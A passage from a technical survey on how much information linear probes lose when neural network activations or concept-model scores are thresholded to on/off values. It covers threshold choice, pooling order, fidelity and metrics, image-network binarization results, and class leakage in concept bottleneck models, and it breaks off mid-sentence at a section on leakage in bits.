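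The meaning of "above zero" depends on how the feature dictionary sets activations to zero. Tillman and Mossing trained their sparse autoencoder with TopK, which keeps the 64 largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore turn off just because other features became stronger. For probing, they replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which keeps activations above a threshold θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. They chose one θ for all features so that an average of 64 were active per token. Thresholding JumpReLU's outputs at zero is equivalent to thresholding its inputs at θ.

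Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide some evidence on how well the above-zero rule detects features. They trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so they could check whether a feature was on when it should have been. Autoencoders with more active features per input missed fewer true occurrences but produced more false positives. When the strengths of the true features varied more, every type of autoencoder detected them less well, because weak occurrences were hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping features.

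A threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice for binarizing concept probabilities, even if the scores separate the classes perfectly. Suppose a model outputs 0.3 when a concept is present and 0.02 when it is absent, and the label is whether the concept is present. If half of the images contain the concept, the continuous probe is right on all of them. A threshold of 0.5 turns every score into 0, so the binary probe is right on only half. With a threshold of 0.1, the binary probe is also right on every image, which removes the 50-point gap in accuracy.

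The researcher also needs to know which scale the scores are on. Some of the models that Saralajew and colleagues study produce scores between −1 and 1, which a sigmoid turns into probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 would be much stricter if applied directly to the scores. The paper gives a cut-off of 0 for matching binary patterns to species, but doesn't state the cut-off for its binary probe.

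Setting the threshold at a fraction of the maximum handles different scales but is vulnerable to outliers. The heavy-tailed feature from earlier is 0 on 90% of inputs, 1 on 9.9% and 100 on 0.1%. At 20% of the maximum, the threshold is 20, so nearly all active inputs count as off. If the label is whether the feature is active, the binary probe is right on only 90.1% of inputs, while a threshold of zero would give 100%.

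Tuning each threshold on labelled data avoids these failures, but it gives the binary probe extra parameters that the continuous probe doesn't have. A dictionary of 16,000 features needs 16,000 thresholds, and with a few hundred validation examples, many of them will fit noise. Researchers can avoid using labels by turning each unit on for a fixed share of inputs, much as Network Dissection sets a separate level for each unit. Whichever rule they use, the comparison is worth repeating at several thresholds. If the accuracy gap disappears at one of them, the original threshold probably caused it.

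### Pooling before or after thresholding

A language model produces one activation vector per token, so the researcher can pool activations across tokens either before or after thresholding, and the order can change the result. The following table shows one feature's activations on three texts of three tokens each, with a threshold of 1.

| Text | Token activations | Sum, then threshold | Threshold, then sum | Threshold, then maximum |
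|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the researcher sums the activations before thresholding, the feature is on in all three texts. Thresholding first and then summing gives the number of tokens on which the feature was on, which is different for each text. These counts aren't binary, so they still give a probe graded information about how often a concept occurs.

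With maximum pooling, the order makes no difference, because the largest activation exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one activation does:

max(d₁, d₂, d₃) = 1 if max(s₁, s₂, s₃) > t, and 0 otherwise

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the activations on the three tokens, t is the threshold, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the binarized activations. Summing non-negative activations and then thresholding at zero gives the same result, because the sum is positive exactly when at least one activation is positive.

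Gallifant and colleagues sum each feature's activations over all tokens and threshold the sum at 1. They describe the resulting bit as showing whether the feature was triggered above zero, but a feature with an activation of 0.9 on one token and 0 elsewhere counts as off. In text A, the feature counts as on. The length of the text also affects the bit, because an activation of 0.01 on each of 200 tokens adds up to 2, which is above the threshold.

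To measure an encoding gap, the researcher should pool the activations once and then threshold the pooled vector, so that both probes start from the same numbers. If the continuous probe is given summed activations while the binary probe is given the maximum over thresholded tokens, the gap includes the effects of both thresholding and pooling.

### Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers

As mentioned earlier, a model and a probe that are each right on 70% of images may agree on only 40%. For 100 images, the breakdown would be:

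| Number of images | Model | Probe | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 30 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 30 | Wrong | Right | No |

If the two probes have accuracies a and b, their agreement (fidelity) can be as low as a + b − 100%, or zero if that is negative, and as high as 100% − |a − b|. For example, if both accuracies are 70%, fidelity can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

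Saralajew and colleagues tested a simple classification rule on the concept scores of a concept embedding model, a concept bottleneck model that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. They gave each bird species a binary code from its annotated concepts, binarized the model's concept scores, and chose the species whose code differed from the binarized scores in the fewest places. This rule was right on 70.50% of images and agreed with the model on 79.50%. The model itself was right on about 77%, so given only the two accuracies, the agreement could have been anywhere from roughly 47% to 94%.

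They also applied the rule to a model designed to restrict class information in its concept scores. The rule was right on 45.05% of images, the continuous probe on 44.99% and the binary probe on 47.58%. They conclude from these similar accuracies that nearest-code decisions approximate the predictions well. This may be true, but with accuracies below 50%, the rule and the continuous probe could get these results without ever giving the same answer. Reporting how often the two agree would show whether the conclusion holds. Measuring agreement with the model's own output wouldn't help, because its final classification stage was never trained and performs at chance.

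The same caution applies to the continuous and binary probes. An encoding gap of zero only means that n_c and n_b are equal. If both are zero, the probes succeed on the same inputs. If both are large, thresholding has lost information needed to classify some inputs but made others easier to classify, and the two effects cancel out.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

The choice of metric can decide which probe looks better. Accuracy counts correct answers, so when one class is rare, it mostly reflects performance on the common class. F1 ignores correctly rejected negatives:

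F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of positives that the probe labels positive, FP is the number of negatives that it labels positive, and FN is the number of positives that it labels negative. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold that separates "yes" from "no".

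Suppose a test set has 10 positive and 90 negative inputs. The continuous probe correctly flags six positives and wrongly flags one negative. It scores those six positives above every negative, and the four it misses above the other 89 negatives. The binary probe correctly flags nine positives and wrongly flags five negatives, but it uses one feature, so it produces only two different scores.

| Metric | Continuous probe | Binary probe |
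|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.922 |

The continuous probe has higher accuracy and AUC, but the binary probe has higher F1. Lowering the continuous probe's decision boundary until the four positives it missed are classified correctly would raise its accuracy to 99% and its F1 to 0.95. The binary probe's higher F1 is therefore due to the position of the continuous probe's boundary, rather than to information that only the binary pattern contains.

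The same probe can score very differently on different metrics. Logistic probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained directly on their artificial activations reached an average accuracy of 0.9998 and an AUC of 0.9999, but an F1 of 0.974. Only 34 of the 16,384 features are on in an average input, so for a typical feature, a probe that always predicts "absent" would be right about 99.8% of the time and have an F1 of zero.

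Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoid the problem by using equal numbers of positive and negative images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. A difference in macro F1 isn't an encoding gap as defined earlier, and its size isn't comparable with a difference in accuracy.

### Control conditions

When both probes do worse than the model itself, the fitting procedure might be at fault. To check this, Saralajew and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a richer representation, the internal vectors of the concept embedding model. With concept labels made separately for each image, the probe reached 68.56% accuracy and the model 67.52%. With one set of concept labels per species, the probe reached 74.98% and the model 76.91%. The fitting procedure can therefore recover nearly all of the model's accuracy when the information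 is available. But the check doesn't show that the binary probe's threshold was well placed, and they had no equivalent check for the ordinary concept bottleneck model.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a different control to test whether a probe detects the concept at all. They trained a second probe on images that the first had wrongly classified as containing the concept. The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, while the probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in similar surroundings, had a similarity of 0.44. Repeating this test with binary activations could show whether thresholding makes a probe more or less dependent on things that merely accompany the concept.

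Three more controls would make an encoding gap easier to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues don't use them, so for their results they remain proposals.

One option is to use more than two quantization levels. In the earlier example with four classes at activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, a single threshold gives at most 50% accuracy, two thresholds give 75%, and three give 100%. A gradual rise like this suggests that the probe uses the strength of the activation. If adding one threshold instead recovers all the lost accuracy, the original threshold may have been in the wrong place. The researcher can check this by using the new threshold alone.

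Another control randomly shuffles each feature's activation strengths among the inputs where that feature is on, separately in the training and test sets. If a feature has activations 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0.5 on five inputs, shuffling might give 0, 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0.2. This preserves the on/off patterns and the overall distribution of strengths, but the strengths no longer carry information about individual inputs. The researcher then fits a new continuous probe to the shuffled values. If its accuracy falls to that of the binary probe, the original strengths carried useful information. If it falls further, random variation in strength is making the linear fit harder, and the encoding gap understates how much the original strengths contributed.

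A network of the same design with random weights can serve as a baseline. Random ReLU units can preserve the angles between inputs in their on/off patterns, so a small encoding gap may appear before training. If the trained network has a similar gap, the gap alone isn't evidence that training produced on/off concepts.

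## How much do linear classifiers lose on the on/off patterns of image networks?

A linear classifier may lose almost nothing in the last layers of an image network when every active unit counts as 1, whatever its strength. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) showed this for AlexNet in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They recorded the activations of seven layers, set every value above zero to 1, and trained linear classifiers on both the original and the binarized activations. The classifiers had to recognise 20 kinds of object, such as bicycles, cats and sofas, in PASCAL VOC 2007, which has about 5,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for testing.

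AlexNet had learned to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes, so these classifiers predict the PASCAL labels, not the network's own outputs.

Agrawal and colleagues report mean average precision instead of accuracy. For each kind of object, the classifier ranks all test photographs by score. Precision at a given rank is the share of photographs up to that rank that contain the object. Average precision is essentially the average of these shares at the ranks where the photograph contains the object. If only the photographs ranked first and fourth show a bicycle, the average precision for bicycles is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%. The final score is the mean over all 20 kinds.

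| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Loss (points) | Share of activations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 25.1% | 17.7% | 7.4 | 87.5% |
| conv-2 | 45.3% | 43.0% | 2.3 | 44.5% |
| conv-3 | 50.7% | 47.2% | 3.5 | 31.8% |
| conv-4 | 54.5% | 51.5% | 3.0 | 32.0% |
| conv-5 | 65.6% | 60.8% | 4.8 | 27.7% |
| fc-6 | 71.7% | 71.5% | 0.2 | 16.1% |
| fc-7 | 74.1% | 73.7% | 0.4 | 21.6% |

The "conv" layers are convolutional, so they apply the same filters at many positions in the image. The "fc" layers are fully connected, so every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer.

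Agrawal and colleagues call the losses negligible, which is fair for fc-6 and fc-7, where the losses are no larger than the error margins of 0.3 to 0.4 points. That description understates the loss at conv-1, where the score falls by almost 30%, and arguably at conv-5.

They also tested conv-5 on object detection, where the classifier has to find the object as well as name it. Binarization lowered the score from 47.6% to 45.7%. Taking each filter's maximum over the image, which keeps the activation strengths but discards their positions, lowered it to 25.4%. The position of a filter's response evidently matters far more for detection than its strength. For classification from the same layer, discarding strengths lowered the score by 4.8 points, compared with 3.1 for discarding positions.

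The result for the fully connected layers had a practical use in image search, where researchers were trying at the time to design short binary codes. AlexNet's on/off patterns provided a usable code without extra training. At 32 bits per number, the 4,096 activations of fc-6 take up 16,384 bytes per photograph, while the binary pattern takes up 512.

### Depth and the share of active units

The large loss in conv-1 might come from its high share of active units. If 87.5% of activations are above zero, most bits are 1 whatever the photograph shows. After thresholding, a unit that is on for a share p of inputs carries at most

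−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit if the unit is on half the time, but only 0.54 bits if it is on 87.5% of the time.

The other layers don't support this explanation. In fc-6, 16.1% of activations are above zero, so the limit is 0.64 bits per unit. That is hardly more than in conv-1, yet the loss is only 0.2 points. Between conv-2 and conv-5, the share of active units falls from 44.5% to 27.7%, while the loss rises from 2.3 to 4.8 points. The link between active units and losses therefore depends mostly on conv-1.

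Depth doesn't explain the losses neatly either, because conv-5 loses more than the three layers before it. Wide layers should lose less, for the geometric reasons given earlier, but conv-5 loses more than fc-6 despite having more than twice as many units (9,216, from 256 filters at 36 positions). This is possibly because the units of a convolutional layer are far from independent, since neighbouring positions share their filters and much of their input.

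The clearest break in the table is between the convolutional and the fully connected layers. But these layers differ in several ways, and results from seven layers of a single network can't separate the causes. Pooling alone can change the share of active units considerably. The figures for conv-1, conv-2 and conv-5 describe units that output the maximum of several neighbouring activations. If nine neighbouring units were each on 20% of the time, independently, their maximum would be above zero 87% of the time. A better test would use a single layer and raise the threshold until fewer units were on.

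Jung and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with on/off patterns in two small networks while the networks were running. They also found that this hurt performance most in the middle layers and worked well in the last convolutional layer. In both networks that layer sits directly below the classification layer, so closeness to the output may matter more than whether a layer is convolutional.

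Conv-5 has a few units that resemble detectors for one kind of object, but it is mostly a population code, so a small loss from binarizing doesn't mean that single units act as switches for single objects. Agrawal and colleagues counted how many of its 256 filters a linear classifier needs, using continuous activations. Reaching half of the full performance took one filter for people, two for cats and 25 for sofas. Reaching 90% took around 30 to 40 filters for most kinds of object.

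### Thresholds suited to each unit

The poor result for conv-1 may be due more to the threshold than to the layer. Most of conv-1's activations are above zero, so a higher threshold chosen for each unit might preserve more information.

*An Out-of-the-box Full-network Embedding for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that adapts to each unit in this way. It collects activations from every layer of a trained network, averages those of each convolutional filter over all positions, and standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then converts each standardised value to 1, 0 or −1. According to *Building Graph Representations of Deep Vector Embeddings* (2017), values above 0.15 become 1, which marks the feature as unusually strong for the image, values below −0.25 become −1, which marks it as unusually weak, and the rest become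 0.

A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes, did better with these coarse values than with finer ones. The most direct test of the role of activation strength starts with features where only the middle range is set to 0 and all other values are unchanged. Converting those other values to −1 and 1 improved accuracy on eight of nine datasets. The SVM also trained between 20 and 100 times faster on the three-valued features than on the standardised continuous ones.

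The improvement could come from limiting rare large values, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example. *Building Graph Representations* likewise credits the three-valued step with reducing noise and regularizing the features. But these features have three levels instead of two and combine all layers, so the result can't show whether a better threshold would recover what the classifier loses at conv-1.

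### Comparing faces by 512 bits

Face verification is a more demanding test, because the system must decide whether two photographs show the same person, even for people who were not in its training data. In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) built a network for this task called DeepID2+ and trained it on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. They binarized the 512 units of its top hidden layer and tested the original and binarized versions on 6,000 photo pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection. The correct answers were again labels, either "same person" or "different people".

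Sun and colleagues compared the photographs in two ways. They first used Joint Bayesian, a statistical model that estimates how much more probable two activation vectors are if they come from the same person than if they come from different people. They fitted it to photographs of 2,000 other people. Its score contains products of activations, so it isn't a linear probe, although it plays a similar role. They also used the Hamming distance between the two on/off patterns, which has no learned weights.

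| | Continuous, Joint Bayesian | Binary, Joint Bayesian | Binary, Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 98.70% | 97.67% | 96.45% |
| 25 networks | 99.47% | 99.12% | 97.47% |

Each of the 25 networks processes a different region of the face. Combining them reduces the binarization loss from 1.03 points to 0.35, as expected when many more units contribute to the pattern.

Binarization raises the number of wrong answers out of 6,000 from about 78 to 140 for one network, and from about 32 to 53 for all 25. The losses in accuracy look small because accuracy is close to 100%. Sun and colleagues conclude that which units are active matters more than their exact values. The results support this, but the exact values are still useful for face recognition, since removing them leads to over 60% more mistakes.

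Replacing the learned similarity measure lowers accuracy more than discarding the activation strengths does. Switching from Joint Bayesian to Hamming distance on the same binary patterns lowers accuracy by a further 1.22 points with one network and 1.65 points with 25. There is no matching figure for an unlearned distance between the continuous vectors, so the Hamming results can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by binarizing.

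DeepID2+ gives further reason to doubt that sparse activity explains small losses. On average, 292 of its 512 units (57%) are on for a photograph, compared with 16% in AlexNet's fc-6, yet thresholding causes only small losses in both layers.

In DeepID2+, the best single unit for a particular person or attribute, such as being male, reached about 97% accuracy in some cases. A linear classifier that answers a yes/no question from one unit just applies a threshold to it, so binarizing the unit at that threshold would lose no accuracy, though binarizing at zero might.

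Sun and colleagues also show an example in which covering part of a face changes the activation strengths but leaves the on/off pattern mostly intact. This suggests that binary patterns could work better than activation strengths on damaged or partly hidden images.

### The on/off pattern of a whole network

Another approach is to record which units are on in every layer and give a classifier the combined pattern. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, did this for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression on the patterns to predict the true labels. For four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they compare the result with native accuracy:

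| Network | Logistic regression on the on/off pattern | Native accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 92.19% | 91.43% | +0.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.55% | 90.42% | −0.87 |
| ResNet-20 | 88.76% | 90.44% | −1.68 |
| ResNet-32 | 89.05% | 90.45% | −1.40 |

A linear classifier on the on/off patterns comes within two points of each network's own accuracy, and slightly exceeds it for VGG-19. He and colleagues report no second probe on the continuous activations of the same units, so these differences aren't encoding gaps. A continuous probe might have beaten the network's own accuracy by more than the binary one did.

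The combined pattern also contains far more bits than the pattern of any one layer. Based on the listed layer sizes, VGG-19 has about 250,000 ReLU units for a CIFAR-10 image if its convolutions preserve the image's width and height, compared with 4,096 in its last hidden layer. The network's output stage receives only that last layer, while the logistic regression can also use edges and textures from the early layers. The logistic regression could therefore do well even if thresholding had removed a lot of information from the last layer.

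He and colleagues checked each layer's contribution in smaller, fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 40 units each. The first layer gave almost every image its own pattern, but classifiers did relatively poorly on those patterns. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and accuracy improved. In these networks, the last layer's 40 bits were about as useful as all 200 together, but the networks were much less accurate than VGG-19.

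Again, we can't infer much about agreement from equal accuracy. Given the figures for VGG-19, the logistic regression and the network could give the same answer on anywhere from 83.6% to 99.2% of images.

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He and colleagues applied a k-nearest-neighbour classifier to the on/off patterns of five convolutional networks on MNIST. This classifier gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar patterns. Its accuracy ranged from 98.59% to 99.49% across the networks. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) had already used nearest neighbours on patterns of active units in a convolutional network, and made only 65 errors on MNIST. Both results show that images of the same digit tend to switch on similar units, though neither involves a linear probe.

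Logistic regression on MNIST patterns appears in experiments with fully connected networks, where He and colleagues varied the width, the training time and the amount of training data:

- **Width.** In networks with one hidden layer, widening the layer from 3 to 100 units raised the accuracy of simple classifiers on MNIST patterns from about 25% to over 90% for logistic regression. Three binary units allow only eight patterns, too few for ten digits. On CIFAR-10, networks with five hidden layers started at 32–45% with 10 units per layer and reached about 50% as the layers widened to 200.
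- **Training time.** Accuracy rose steadily as the networks trained. An untrained network already gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, but classifiers performed poorly on these patterns.
- **Training data.** On CIFAR-10, logistic regression improved from about 15% to 45% as the training set grew from a handful of images to tens of thousands.

Widening the network, training it longer and giving it more samples also make the network itself more accurate. A network trained on ten photographs, for example, will have learned very little, whether or not its activations are thresholded. The trends therefore show that better networks have more useful on/off patterns, but not that the encoding gap shrinks. To show that, He and colleagues would have needed to train a probe on the continuous activations in every setting.

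The poor result for untrained networks doesn't rule out a small encoding gap before training, because the MNIST networks in that experiment had only 40 to 60 hidden units. The on/off patterns of a much wider random layer would preserve the angles between images far more precisely.

The classifiers on the on/off patterns became less accurate but still worked when He and colleagues gave random labels to 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST training images.

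### Units that are never fully off

Most of these experiments used ReLU networks, where zero is a natural threshold. Vision transformers commonly use GELU, a smoother function that turns negative pre-activations into small negative numbers, never below about −0.17, instead of zero. Thresholding at zero still recovers the sign of the pre-activation, but a negative unit's output isn't exactly zero. Many encoders also end in a vector whose entries can take large positive or negative values, so these entries have no obvious "off" state.

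*The Sign Code* (2026) covers such functions by writing each activation as a sign (−1 or 1) times a magnitude. It reports that the signs alone can recover the full model's accuracy with ReLU, GELU, tanh and SiLU (a close relative of GELU), and that the magnitudes are largely redundant. If this holds up, the small losses in AlexNet's last layers were not specific to ReLU.

Part of the evidence comes from altering activations in running networks, either by flipping signs at random and keeping the magnitudes or by replacing the magnitudes and keeping the signs. The signs mattered more, but the two interventions may not disturb a layer equally. Flipping each sign with 50% probability moves a vector by about 90 degrees on average, whatever the layer encodes. Giving every entry the same magnitude moves a random vector by only about 37 degrees, according to the Anderson and Berg calculation mentioned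 earlier. Some of the difference would therefore appear even in a layer of random numbers. A fairer comparison would match the size of the two disturbances.

Jamil's 2025 dissertation at Colorado State University, *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, uses the on/off patterns of ReLU layers to compare supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. According to the abstract, the patterns take up about a sixtieth of the space of the continuous activations and reveal differences in redundancy and robustness between the two kinds of training. The full text is under embargo until January 2028.

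Jamil also develops Quant-CAM, which uses binary activations to highlight the parts of an image that led to a network's decision. On ResNet-50, it beat an established method, Score-CAM, by 8% on a deletion test and 2% on an insertion test. These tests remove or restore the highlighted parts and record how the network's score changes. They therefore reflect the network's behaviour more directly than a probe trained on labels does, but they don't measure how accurately a linear classifier could use the binary activations. The abstract gives no probe accuracies and mentions transformers only as networks to which Quant-CAM extends.

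*Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026) uses binary codes to train an encoder rather than thresholding its activations afterwards. The encoder learns by passing information about images through a binary channel, but it supplies continuous features to later tasks. Linear probes on these features did better when the test images differed greatly from the training images. This suggests that a binary training task can improve continuous features, but the experiment did not measure how much the probes would lose if those features were thresholded.

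## Why do continuous concept scores reveal more about the class than yes/no concepts?

Two photographs that both contain a concept can receive different scores for it, and the difference may depend on the class. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so yes/no concepts can't distinguish them. Suppose, though, that the model scores fur at 0.9 and tail at 0.6 on every cat, and fur at 0.6 and tail at 0.9 on every dog. The label predictor, the part of the model that predicts the class from the concepts, can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two scores.

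In this model, a tail score of 0.6 indicates the class "cat", although it could be read as mild doubt about the tail. This extra class information in the score is called leakage. Thresholding at 0.5 turns every tail score above that into 1 and removes the extra information. A linear probe on the continuous scores could also use it, so leakage is one possible cause of a positive encoding gap.

### Joint, sequential and independent training

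How much a model leaks depends on how researchers train it. Koh and colleagues compare three procedures. In independent training, they fit the label predictor to human annotations of the concepts, so it receives predicted scores only at test time. In sequential training, they train the concept predictor first, freeze it, and fit the label predictor to its scores. In joint training, they train both parts at once and minimise

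class loss + λ · concept loss

where λ sets the importance of predicting the concepts correctly.

Joint training can reward leakage directly. Suppose two equally common species both have curved beaks, and no other concept separates them. If the model scores the beak at 0.9 on both, the label predictor can only guess, which gives a class loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per image. Lowering the score to 0.6 on one species raises the average concept loss by

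(ln 0.9 − ln 0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.20

but it also makes the species distinguishable, which can bring the class loss close to zero. The total loss therefore falls if λ is below about 3.4. A larger λ weakens the incentive without removing it. Scores of 0.89 and 0.90 would add very little concept loss, although the label predictor would need much larger weights to tell them apart.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong leakage in jointly trained models that grade arthritis from knee x-rays. They gave each model only one of the ten concepts. The joint models had a root mean square error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while models given the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint model's single concept score must therefore have carried information about the grade that the concept itself lacks.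 Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42.

Margeloiu and colleagues saw no such effect with sequential or independent training, but the sequential models had a slightly lower error than the independent ones for every concept, by 0.01 to 0.08. Both use the same concept predictor, so the difference comes from the label predictor. The sequential models' label predictor may have learned to use leaked information, or to allow for errors in the predicted concepts.

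Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide a clearer comparison of the procedures. Their models recognise handwritten digits from six measurements, such as thickness and slant, each sorted into small, medium or large. These categories say rather little about which digit it is. The following native accuracies are for a label predictor that also produces logical rules:

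| Training | Digit accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 46.31% | 89.94% |
| Independent, soft concepts | 45.10% | 89.94% |
| Sequential, soft concepts | 52.26% | 89.94% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.07% | 90.58% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.02% | 87.92% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.17% | 83.38% |

Switching from hard concepts to joint training with λ = 1 more than doubles digit accuracy but lowers concept accuracy by only two points. High concept accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't leak.

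Continuous scores helped only when the label predictor was trained on them. With independent training, they gave no advantage over yes/no concepts because the label predictor had learned from yes/no annotations. A linear probe on continuous scores is trained on those scores, like the label predictor in sequential training, so it can use leaked information even if the model's own label predictor doesn't.

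### Leakage when the concept predictor never receives the class

Concept scores can reveal extra information about the class even under sequential training, where the concept predictor learns without any class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer to both was always no. They then trained a label predictor to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the true concept values allowed only 50% accuracy, but the label predictor reached 69%.

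Continuous scores reveal more about the class because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Images of different digits tend to lie at different distances, even when they are all on the "no" side. The "four" and "five" scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction of variation in the images. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

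The amount of leakage also depends on whether the predicted concept scores pass through a sigmoid, which compresses large differences. In a synthetic task with three mutually exclusive concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts, 95.9% from unbounded predicted scores, and 89.5% from predicted scores passed through a sigmoid. An encoding gap may likewise depend on whether the researcher records the scores before or after the sigmoid.

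Even meaningless concepts leak. For another experiment with digits, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random hyperplanes through the space of images and defined each concept as lying on one side of a hyperplane. They then predicted whether a digit was odd or even from hard and soft versions of these concepts, averaging over ten runs:

| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
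| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% | 14.1 |

The classifiers were networks with two hidden layers rather than linear probes, so these differences aren't encoding gaps. Still, they surprisingly grow with the number of concepts, whereas the earlier results on random hyperplanes suggest they would shrink.

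Continuous scores may reveal more about the class because of how Mahinpei and colleagues drew the hyperplanes. They chose every weight between 0 and 1, so the directions of two hyperplanes are typically only about 41 degrees apart, rather than about 90. Each concept probably measures little more than how much ink the digit contains. A hundred yes/no concepts that measure nearly the same thing provide little more information than fifty, while the continuous scores retain the small differences between concepts.

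### Synthetic data with uninformative concepts

The digit experiments do not show how much of the soft concepts' advantage comes from leakage and how much from legitimate uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed synthetic datasets to separate the two.

Their simplest dataset, Blobs, consists of four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is whether a point lies in one of the upper two clusters, and each half contains one cluster of each class:

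| Height of cluster centre | Concept | Class | Sigmoid of height |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Knowing the yes/no concept doesn't help predict the class. But if the concept score rises with height, as in the last column, each cluster has its own range of scores, so a classifier can recover the class.

Lockhart and colleagues tested for such information with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the three training points with the most similar scores. They compared ordinary soft and hard concepts with two versions based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network many times with a different random selection of units switched off each time. One version averages the soft scores across runs, while the other thresholds the score in every run and averages the resulting zeros and ones.

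| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Average of thresholded scores | Average of soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 49.5% | 85.6% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| No-concept blobs | 47.4% | 98.1% | 48.7% | 97.9% |
| Ambiguous blobs | 48.6% | 99.5% | 59.5% | 99.8% |
| Overlapping blobs | 51.9% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Odd or even, concept digits removed | 50.5% | 67.3% | 50.2% | 64.9% |
| Odd or even, all digits | 59.6% | 64.2% | 59.8% | 62.7% |

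In the no-concept dataset, the concept is absent from every point. Soft concepts still give 98.1% accuracy, while hard concepts give roughly chance accuracy. The digit tasks repeat the odd-or-even experiment with two digits as concepts. When those digits are present, hard concepts should give about 60% accuracy, because they determine the answer for a fifth of the images and the classifier has to guess on the rest. The measured accuracy was 59.6%.

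In the overlapping dataset, the clusters with and without the concept lie on top of each other for one class, so the input doesn't show whether the concept is present. For the other class, the concept is clear. Uncertainty about the concept therefore identifies the class. Hard (yes/no) concepts discard this uncertainty and give 51.9% accuracy, while the average of thresholded scores gives 95.2%.

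To see why that average keeps the uncertainty but removes other differences, suppose four dropout runs give these scores:

| Image | Scores in four runs | Average score | Share of scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Q | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| R | 0.45, 0.60, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

P and Q become identical because all their scores exceed the threshold, while R stands out as uncertain. Averaging the soft scores instead keeps P and Q distinct, and in the experiments it preserved nearly all the leakage.

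Lockhart and colleagues conclude that averaging thresholded scores removes leakage while preserving the ability to reason about uncertainty. Results on the overlapping dataset support the claim about uncertainty, though accuracy varied between 69.8% and 100% across 20 repeats. On the ambiguous dataset, where the clusters overlap only slightly, accuracy was only 59.5%. The method captures uncertainty only when it is large enough for some runs to cross the threshold.

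A nearest-neighbour classifier can also use information that a linear probe can't. In Blobs, the class alternates as the score rises. A linear probe on one score can only separate low scores from high ones, so it would classify at most three of the four cluster centres correctly. With a linear probe, the encoding gap would be about 25 points, compared with the 36 points Lockhart and colleagues measured.

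### Leakage in bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure leakage as the information about the class y that soft concepts add to hard ones:

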